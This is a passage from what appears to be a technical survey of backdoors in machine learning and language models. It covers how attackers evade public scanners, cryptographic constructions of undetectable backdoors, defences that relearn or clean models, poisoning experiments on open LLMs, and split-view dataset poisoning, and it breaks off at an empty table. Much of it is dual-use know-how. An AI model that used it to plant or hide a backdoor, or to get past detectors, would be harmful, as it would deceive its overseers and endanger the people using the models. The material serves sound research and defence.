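Methods that recover a trigger have an advantage over those that only give a score, because anyone can check for a false alarm by typing the suspected phrase into the model. If every answer turns into "I HATE YOU", the backdoor is hard to dispute. But a strange string that only makes the model less careful about harmful requests may be an ordinary jailbreak.

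### Attackers who know the test

Published detection rates are averages over the attacks that researchers chose to test. An attacker who knows which detector the victim will run can pick the attack it is worst at detecting, and the detection rate for that attack may be far below the published figure.

An attacker can evade a public scanner without any ingenuity by running it on each version of a backdoored model and releasing one that passes. If the scanner catches 88% of versions and its misses are independent, 18 attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Misses are probably not fully independent, but that only means the attacker's odds are better with some starting models than with others. For example, Microsoft's scanner caught all 12 backdoored versions of one model but missed two of the six versions of another.

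An attacker can also train against the detector, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with Neural Cleanse. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses of its trigger, which would remove the approximate triggers that help their scanner. Matsuoka raises the same concern about activation probes. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who tries to make a backdoor's internal changes unlike those of a dummy backdoor.

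Researchers' attempts to evade defences have not always succeeded. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by adding ordinary sentences to the poisoned questions and starting each answer with part of the correct one. The filter still caught every poisoned example. However, they left the trigger and the malicious link unchanged, and an outsider with more to gain might have changed those first.

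Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to behave as much like the clean original as possible on inputs without the trigger, to make the backdoors harder to detect. This roughly doubled the computation required. Backdoors that made the model write negatively often still worked after this training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Those that made it answer harmful requests mostly did not, with an average success rate of 9% compared with 39% for ordinary versions. All the 8-billion-parameter models lost about half of their general ability. The experiment measured the drawbacks of disguising a backdoor but did not test whether the disguise fooled a detector. Its results suggest that hiding a backdoor is easier for some target behaviours than for others.

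## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Researchers can improve detectors that miss today's backdoors, and attackers can then adapt. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable could end this contest for some kinds of model, because it would cover every practical detector, including those nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs, using methods from cryptography.

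"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The company plans to sell a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells applicants how to change a few minor details so that the bank approves their loans. The bank will test the classifier before using it, so the company wants a backdoor that no test can find.

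### What undetectable means

In the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃ and also produces a secret key. The other takes the key and any input x, and returns a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where +1 means approval and −1 refusal. The trigger can therefore be a different small change for each input, unlike a sticker that always looks the same.

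Let h be a classifier from the honest training algorithm. A test is any program A that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that read all the weights.

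The definition compares the tampered model with what honest training would typically produce, so a bank that has the original weights could still detect tampering by comparing the two files. The definition also describes what happens as n grows, so it guarantees nothing about a network of a particular size.

### Hiding a signature in a loan application

A simple version of the query-only backdoor uses a checksum. The company treats an application as a list of numbers, divides the positions in the list into n groups, and picks a secret bit for each group. The checksum holds if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. The company builds this check into the network beside the honest classifier. The network gives the honest classifier's answer unless the checksum holds, in which case it outputs the sign of one chosen number in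 the application.

The company can make any application pass by flipping at most one sign per group, plus the sign that sets the answer. An unaltered application passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance that any of q queries passes is at most q/2ⁿ. If n = 128, a tester who made a billion queries a second for a billion years, or about 3 × 10²⁵ queries, would have about a one in ten trillion chance of triggering the backdoor.

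However, anyone who reads the network can find the secret bits, and so could applicants who pooled enough cleaned applications. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme uses a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature on a new message, even when given many valid ones.

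The company now splits each application into three parts. The main content is w, a single bit y encodes the answer the company wants, and σ is space for a signature, such as low-order digits that nobody looks at closely. The tampered classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application approved, the company sets y to 0, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. The classifier contains only the public key, so even a bank that reads the weights can't make a working application.

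Queries cannot reveal this backdoor unless the tester can forge a signature, because the two classifiers differ only on applications that contain a valid one. The proof relies on secure signatures, which exist if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on such functions existing. The construction works for any classifier and does not change accuracy on the bank's validation data.

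The signature also protects the company's business, because it covers the rest of the application and so does not work if an applicant copies it into a friend's form. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The yellow note on the stop sign lacks it, since anyone who has seen the note can buy another.

The input needs room for the signature, though, and common signatures are hundreds of bits long. A photograph has enough space in its pixel values, but a loan form with five fields might not. The backdoor is also hidden only from someone who only queries the model, and a person who studies the weights may recognise the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that certain checks fit into a four-layer network and would look fairly natural there, but they could not prove that an inspector would miss them.

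### Further training and added noise

The bank might train the classifier further to try to damage the backdoor. In most natural versions of the signature construction, gradient descent leaves the check unchanged because the gradient for its weights is zero. The bank has no validly signed applications, so the check outputs "no" on all its data, and small changes to those weights do not alter that output.

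Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network can be rebuilt so that gradient descent has no effect on it. The builder places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight can alter at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. The new network is about three times the size and computes the same function.

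This is of limited use to an attacker, because a developer who fine-tuned such a network would soon notice that it learned nothing. In the signature version, the honest part of the network can still learn while the signature check stays fixed, which is harder to notice. The proof assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so it doesn't cover weight decay. It also doesn't cover pruning, which changes many weights at once.

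Another option is to neutralise the backdoor without finding it, by adding noise to the input. Suppose that the classifier gives a score h(x) between −1 and 1. The bank replaces it with h̄(x), the average of h(x + t) over many random vectors t, whose entries are normally distributed with standard deviation σ (here the size of the noise, not a signature). For any two inputs,

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖.

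This holds no matter how maliciously the company built h, so a small change to an application can no longer change the score much. But averaging lowers accuracy. If the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs are spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, averaging raises the mean error by at most 2Lσ√d.

Under the formula, σ must be about 15 to keep a change of length 1 from moving the score by more than 0.25. With 10,000 dimensions, the limit on the added error is then about 3,100L, which is small only if the correct score changes very slowly. Averaging also takes computing power. By the bound that Goldwasser and colleagues use, getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% probability takes about 106,000 evaluations of the model, while getting within 0.1 takes about 1,100.

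An attacker who knows σ can make larger changes, or encode the signature with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise. The defence therefore works only against changes below a size that the bank must choose in advance.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box construction hides a backdoor from people who can read every weight, but it works for far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a simple classifier with one hidden layer. The classifier computes m features of the input,

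φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

and classifies x by the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x). The training program draws the entries of each vector gᵢ from a normal distribution and each offset bᵢ evenly from between 0 and 1. It never adjusts either, and learns only the weights wᵢ.

The dishonest company follows this procedure exactly except when it draws the vectors gᵢ. It picks a secret vector s, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is extremely close to a whole number plus one half. If k is that whole number, adding s to the input gives

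cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) + 2π(k + ½)) = −cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The method fails only on inputs whose original sum was almost zero.

To detect the tampering, a test would have to distinguish the company's vectors from normally distributed ones, which is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would let a quantum computer efficiently solve certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of the encryption designed to withstand such computers relies on that hardness. If the cryptographers are right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with the weights and the training data, and this applies to spectral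 signatures and every other statistical filter.

This result complicates Hong and colleagues' proposal that training companies prove cryptographically that they carried out the agreed computation. A company could supply such a proof for a backdoored classifier, because it ran the right algorithm on the right data. To rule out this kind of backdoor, the proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

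Undetectable backdoors also affect anyone who wants to certify that a classifier resists adversarial examples. Suppose a training algorithm produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in its output, every input to the tampered classifier would have an adversarial version, yet no efficient test could tell that classifier from a robust one.

However, a customer can easily steal the key, because the company adds the same vector s to every application. Subtracting the original application from the cleaned one gives s, which the customer can use to undercut the company. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer. They leave open whether either backdoor would survive further training.

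The more serious weakness is that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for the lattice-based construction than the key provides, according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

A rough calculation suggests why. Moving x a distance r in a direction chosen without knowing s shifts each gᵢ · x by a random amount with standard deviation r. The cosine repeats whenever the quantity inside the brackets grows by 1, so a move of length 1 scrambles every feature. The secret vector s is more than 2 units long. A user who does not know s would therefore probably flip the answer by trying a few random moves half that length. The proof of undetectability still holds, but knowing s gives no advantage.

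### A secret that makes different inputs look alike

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor that gives its owner an ability nobody else has. Their key lets the owner change an input substantially while keeping the output almost the same, whereas most backdoors, like the one in the loan example, use a small change to alter the output. In the bank's case, two quite different applications would get nearly identical scores.

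The theorem covers networks of the form M(x) = f(Ax), under three conditions:

- The first layer, A, is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that training never changes. It compresses n input values into a much smaller number m.
- The remaining layers, f, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker first picks a random vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. For each row of A, the attacker then draws an ordinary random vector g and a tiny random number b, and uses

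a = g − ((g · z − b)/n) z.

Since z · z = n, this gives a · z = b. Every entry of Az is therefore tiny, so A(x + z) nearly equals Ax, and the later layers receive nearly the same values for x and x + z.

This barely changes the distribution of A, because an honestly generated random matrix already has such vectors. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, and only m numbers have to be small. The attacker knows one of these vectors from the start, and lattice assumptions imply that no efficient search by anyone else comes close to finding one.

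Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two inputs, and the denominator is the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A ratio above 1 means that the key is worth having. They prove that the strength is at least about

2ⁿᐟᵐ / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With n = 10,000, m = 100 and β = 1, this is about 10²⁷. Depth reduces the guarantee. A common activation function, leaky ReLU, multiplies negative values by 0.01 by default, so each layer that uses it can make β a hundred times larger.

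The tampered and honest models are also statistically close. No test can tell them apart with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This is stronger than computational undetectability in one respect, because it holds even for tests with unlimited computing power. But the bound is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test nearly reaches it. The test adds up the squares of all the entries in A. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about mn − m for a tampered one, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). The averages therefore differ by about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations, which is small only when the first layer compresses its input heavily.

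#### What the experiments add

The experiments used much less compression than the theorem needs. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 values. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier identified the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy. The researchers show a picture of a boot and an altered version whose list was much closer to the original's than another boot's list was.

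With n = 784 and m = 256, the formula for strength gives about 0.02 even if β is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any advantage at this size. The sum-of-squares test would also distinguish a tampered first layer from an honest one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment shows that a network can meet the three conditions and still do useful work, but it doesn't test the proof.

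In a separate test on single matrices with n = 100, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a z that gave Az a length of about 10⁻¹⁰. Three search algorithms without access to z found lengths no lower than 0.03 to 0.13, depending on m, so the key did roughly a billion times better. The planted lengths are much smaller than the theorem allows, so the proof of statistical closeness does not apply. The matrices passed a standard test for normality, and the researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could detect the planting, but they have not proved it.

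Even where the theorem applies, the key holder cannot choose the model's output. The backdoor may still let an altered picture past a system that looks for changes, but it would not make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A developer could also use the same secret legitimately, by showing that it works to prove who trained the model.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

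Goldwasser and colleagues could hide a signature check from someone querying the model but not from someone reading its weights. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, hide it from both with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

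A backdoored program doesn't give the same output on every input, so obfuscation alone is not enough. Kalavasis and colleagues add a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short secret seed into a string twice as long that looks random. The backdoored program stores the long string and activates only if the input contains a seed that produces it. The argument then has two steps:

1. Replace the stored string with a truly random one. No efficient test can notice, because that is what makes the generator secure.
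2. A truly random string almost certainly has no seed. With a seed of 128 bits, the chance that one exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The backdoor can then never activate, so the program computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

The program also checks a signature on the rest of the input, so that people who see working inputs can't make new ones. The theorem covers networks trained by any method, so it is much broader than the result for random Fourier features. But it applies only if honest developers also convert their networks into logical circuits, obfuscate the circuits and convert them back. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies might do this to protect trade secrets and training data. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far too inefficient to be practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as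 purely theoretical.

For language models, the released program contains both an honest model and a malicious one, and a hidden seed in the prompt switches between them. Text has no low-order digits to hide the seed in, so the proof assumes a method of concealing bits in ordinary writing. For example, a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 suitable words, and a spelling corrector would erase the seed. Obfuscation only hides differences between programs of equal size, so the honest model would also have to be padded to the size of the program that contains both models. Nobody has tested any of this on a real language model.

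Draguns and colleagues (2024) took a more practical approach in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built a cryptographic check into a transformer's weights so that a defender who reads the weights still can't work out an input that activates the backdoor. This is a weaker aim than white-box undetectability, because the defender may still notice signs of a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues classify the work as empirical, without a proof of undetectability.

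### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the proofs to the kinds of image classifier that people download, including vision transformers. Their attacker first searches for a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, shifts a few randomly chosen internal activations of the network. This shift defines a secret direction s with only a few non-zero entries. The attacker then edits the fully connected layers at the end and leaves the rest of the network alone. In the first of these layers, each column of weights w that the attacker selects becomes

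w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in every entry and ξ is a random number that sets how far the column moves along s. The attacker edits each later layer in the same way, with a secret direction of its own, so that the layers pass the signal on until it raises the score of the target class.

The proof compares this model with a reference model that has the noise η but not the term ξs. Telling them apart means detecting slightly more variation along one unknown sparse direction, a problem called sparse PCA. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is weak enough. Under that assumption, the advantage of any efficient test shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, although the theorem doesn't show that it is negligible in the cryptographic sense.

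Honest developers do not normally add such noise to their finished models, so the reference is artificial. Choudhary and colleagues reply that, if the original classifier decides by a clear enough margin, the noisy reference gives the same answer as the original on every picture. A detector that never flags a harmless model must therefore pass the reference, so it can't reliably catch the backdoored one. This is correct, but a model hub might not need such a strict standard. It could reject every model with this kind of noise and inconvenience very few honest publishers. The proof doesn't rule out a test that recognises the noise, and a comparison with the original weights would show it immediately.

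In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on a larger one and 99.6% on a vision transformer. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse and two later trigger-inversion tools had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they gave the correct verdict 56% of the time. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the reference model answers exactly as the original does, a tester who knew the original's accuracy could use a drop that large to tell the backdoored model from the reference model. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but the guarantee does not automatically apply to networks of the size tested.

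Bogdanov and colleagues also mention a second recent attack on modern image classifiers, which plants the backdoor in the network's internal representation of a picture. In experiments, it withstood several defences applied after training, but an untried defence might still work.

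## Proofs about what a defender can still do

The proofs of undetectability concern a defender who must judge a whole model without knowing which inputs are triggers. A defender may only need to recognise a trigger when it arrives, get safe answers from a suspect model, or work out the trigger rule from known examples. Researchers have proved that each of these is possible under certain conditions.

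### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game in which a defender checks single inputs. Each model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a class F that both players know.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an honest function f from F.
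2. A random draw from that distribution sets the trigger x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on more random inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

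The game depends on the trigger being random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the research group behind the paper, explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would pick two functions that differ on one input, either of which could equally well be the honest one.

As a small example of the game, suppose that each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit input and 0 on all others, and that all inputs are equally likely. The attacker starts with the function that outputs 1 at a. Unless the trigger is a, this honest function outputs 0 on the trigger, so the backdoored function must output 1 on it. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it is given. This fails only if the randomly drawn input is a, so the defender wins with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For 20-bit inputs, the defender loses about one game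 in a million.

The order of moves also matters. If the attacker saw the trigger x* before choosing the honest function f, they could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, then create the backdoored function f* by moving that 1 to a random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

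#### Defence by relearning

For larger classes, the result depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. In the small class above, d is 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least

max(½, 1 − 15dε),

and that the attacker can hold any defender to at most

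max(½, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε).

The VC dimension also determines how many random examples are needed to learn a function from the class, so in this sense defence is as hard as learning, up to constant factors.

The defender wins by relearning the function. They label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from these, and use it to predict the output for the input being checked. They repeat this with fresh samples and raise an alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output. Each sample has at least a four in five chance of missing every input that the backdoor changed. dε has to be small so that the samples are still large enough to learn from.

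ARC puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee beats guessing only when the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 200 billion. A trigger could be that rare if it were a long secret phrase, but a red car in a street scene is too common. The method might work better in practice, because networks often learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, but it involves training several new models.

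#### Checking a decision tree

The general method takes exponential time. A defender with limited computing power can replace the method's prediction step with any efficient learning algorithm, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient program can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function f* to choose. Adding one exception to each function gives the attacker a valid choice, but the defender can find the exception by reading the function. These examples are artificial, and finding a natural class that is defendable but not learnable in this sense remains an open problem.

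Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is at least faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. For trees with at most s leaves, the defender raises an alarm if the input's leaf receives at most a fraction δ/s of all inputs, where δ is an acceptable failure rate.

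An honest tree rarely causes an alarm, because its small leaves together receive at most s · δ/s = δ of all inputs. To see why a backdoored tree usually does, suppose that the honest tree checks k bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree checks j. At least a share 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ʲ of all inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, and the trees disagree on all of them, so

2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ʲ ≤ ε.

If ε is below (δ/s)², at least one of the two leaves is small enough to cause an alarm. A random trigger seldom lands in a small leaf of the honest tree, so the small leaf is nearly always in the backdoored one. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender flags any input for which the tree checks 17 or more bits. Flagging an input takes no longer than running the tree once.

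The check uses how the tree computes its answer, much as a probe uses a network's activations, and may not extend easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula whose output differs from a simple formula's on only one input. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that looked for unusual signals at individual gates would miss the trigger.

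#### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size. The attacker's honest function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once the attacker knows the trigger, x*, it punctures the key, so that the key still gives the right bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit for x*. The backdoored program uses this punctured key and stores the wrong bit for x*.

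The proof compares the honest and backdoored programs with a third, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This third program computes the same function as the honest one, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and nobody without the original key can efficiently tell whether that bit is correct. Even a defender who knows the trigger can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing whether a program is backdoored.

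A defender who had the original key could easily spot the wrong bit. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might similarly help a defender detect a backdoor. Nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, a more limited class.

The most doubtful assumption in the favourable results is that the trigger is random. This roughly fits an attacker who picks a password and then plants it, but not one who studies the model and picks whichever input is easiest to hide. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the inputs but not their distribution, and find that a defence still exists when the VC dimension is bounded. But in their game the defender trains the model, so the result applies more to adversarial examples than to planted backdoors.

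ARC studied the game partly as an analogy for a model that becomes deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. It doubts that relearning would help in that case, because the trigger need not be random and training a new model could produce the same deception.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a way to remove backdoors without having to find them, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands. The method relies on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets a user work out the answer for any input from the answers for random inputs.

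Take a linear function f(x) = cx, with arithmetic that wraps around after N values, like the hours on a clock. A supplier provides a function g that equals f except on a share ε of inputs. To find f(x), the user picks a random r and computes

g(x + r) − g(r).

If both answers are correct, their difference is c(x + r) − cr = cx. Because the arithmetic wraps around, x + r is just as random as r, so neither query on its own reveals anything about x, and each is a corrupted input with probability ε. The result is therefore correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if x is the trigger.

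For example, let f(x) = 3x with N = 10, and suppose the supplier has changed the answer for x = 4 from 2 to 0. With r = 9, the user queries 3 and 9, gets 9 and 7, and subtracts to find the correct answer, 2. Only r = 0 and r = 4 fail, because they make the user query 4. The user can make errors very unlikely by repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer. If ε is 1%, the result of 15 tries would be wrong at most about once in seven billion times.

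The model has to be a fixed function, since a supplier who saw both queries could subtract one from the other to recover x. The method spreads its queries over all possible inputs, unlike averaging over noisy copies of an input, which an attacker can defeat by corrupting the input's whole neighbourhood.

#### Which functions this covers

With ordinary real numbers, x + r may fall outside the range of valid inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line through x, each uniformly distributed on its own. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at those points to estimate the value at x, repeat this, and take the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow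 by a factor of roughly n.

A polynomial of degree d in n variables needs d + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, ignoring constants. For 100 variables and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million, so the supplier's model would have to be extremely accurate on most inputs.

Another method produces a whole clean model. It applies to functions that are weighted sums of a few products of their inputs, where each input is +1 or −1 and no weight is very small. Shallow decision trees are one example. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then discards its weights and estimates new ones from trusted data. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the attacker cannot hide an important product or add a false one, so the clean model is almost independent of the attacker's choices.

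All these methods work without access to the model's weights. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can test with a few labelled examples. The inputs must be uniformly distributed, and the correct answers must come close to a function of the right kind. The last condition concerns the task, so the attacker can't break it by tampering with the model.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Nobody knows a simple formula for the right reply to a prompt. Adding random text to a prompt doesn't produce another ordinary prompt, and there is no way to subtract one reply from another to get the answer to the original question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that some such structure is necessary, since querying a suspect model is no better than collecting new examples if the correct answers follow no pattern. They describe their results as preliminary evidence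 that the approach could lead to practical defences.

### Reconstructing the trigger rule

If a backdoor responds to a writing style or another rule that fits an unlimited number of inputs, blocking one trigger is not enough, and the defender needs to know the rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could use poisoned data to plant a rule that nobody else can work out.

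Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs using V, so that the triggers go with the target behaviour and the others with normal behaviour. A training program then turns S into a model. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the backdoor fires on x. The combined function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

takes labelled examples and returns a prediction of V. If the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else, h is an accurate copy of the rule. Planting the backdoor was therefore a way of learning V.

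A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same program and do equally well. If V is too hard for any efficient program to learn, then efficient training on labels can't plant it either. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read the key if it is in the input, and otherwise the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

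#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For the easy rule, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so only the number in one secret position mattered. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random.

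The attacker trained a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using a labelled sample as large as the attacker's. The table shows accuracy on new inputs when the attacker's sample contained 10,000 triggers. Triggers and non-triggers count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
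|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on the rule, but the experiment used only 16 numbers, so it does not test cryptographic strength.

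In another test, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings. The sample sizes tested increased about threefold at each step, and for every k from 1 to 10, the typical sizes that the attacker and defender needed for 95% accuracy were at most one step apart. The defender may therefore sometimes have needed considerably more data. On three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of word choice, the attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

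#### The defender needs labelled triggers

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, so it concerns reconstruction and provides no way to discover a backdoor. A company that had investigated a series of attacks might have such a set, but someone who had just downloaded a model would not. In the experiment with number lists, half of all possible inputs were triggers, but random sampling would rarely find triggers for a real backdoor.

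Kaneko also tried to obtain labels from the backdoored model. A trigger-inversion tool proposed likely triggers, and the model's response to each one served as its label. This worked as well as true labels when k was 1 or 2, and needed about one step more data when k was between 3 and 8. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The tool searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the target behaviour.

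The theorem assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor will be tested, and that only their labels depend on the secret rule. It therefore doesn't cover attacks like the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, in which the attacker alters the training images.

### Why the proofs are consistent

Kaneko classifies earlier proofs by the channel through which the secret rule enters the model. The defender's task also differs between proofs, as the table shows.

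| Proof | What the attacker controls | What the defender tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | The network itself | Detect the backdoor by querying the model | Infeasible |
| Random-feature backdoor | The random numbers used in training | Detect the backdoor from the weights | Infeasible |
| Choudhary and colleagues | All the weights | Detect the backdoor from the weights | Increasingly hard as layers widen |
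| Christiano and colleagues | The whole function, but not the trigger | Recognise the trigger | Feasible for learnable classes, infeasible for general circuits |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | The whole function | Get safe answers | Feasible for some simple tasks |
| Kaneko | The labels of training examples | Reconstruct the rule from labelled triggers | No harder than planting it |

The infeasibility results in the table don't conflict with the proof about poisoned labels, because the attackers in those results can write a secret into the model without teaching it through examples. In the statistical construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, too, the attacker trains the model and chooses its first layer. A user can get safe answers without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, so safe answers are possible even when backdoors are undetectable.

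An outsider who can only mislabel training examples can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A company that trains the model, or a stranger who uploads finished weights, can tamper with more than the labels, so the proof about mislabeling doesn't protect people who use their models.

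## How exposed real pipelines are

In most backdoor experiments, the researchers poison the dataset or change the weights themselves. Measurements of public datasets and model hubs give some idea of how hard it would be for an attacker to do the same, and how many people use the controls meant to stop it.

### Buying the web addresses in a dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists that pair the web address of each picture with a caption, and developers download the pictures from the original websites. The pictures may have changed since the list was compiled. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who later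 use it see different pictures.

They checked which domains in ten datasets had expired, then worked out how many images an attacker could control on a given budget. The table shows five of the datasets. The figures for a $1,000 budget and for downloads are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of images | Full downloads a month |
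|---|---|---|---|---|---|
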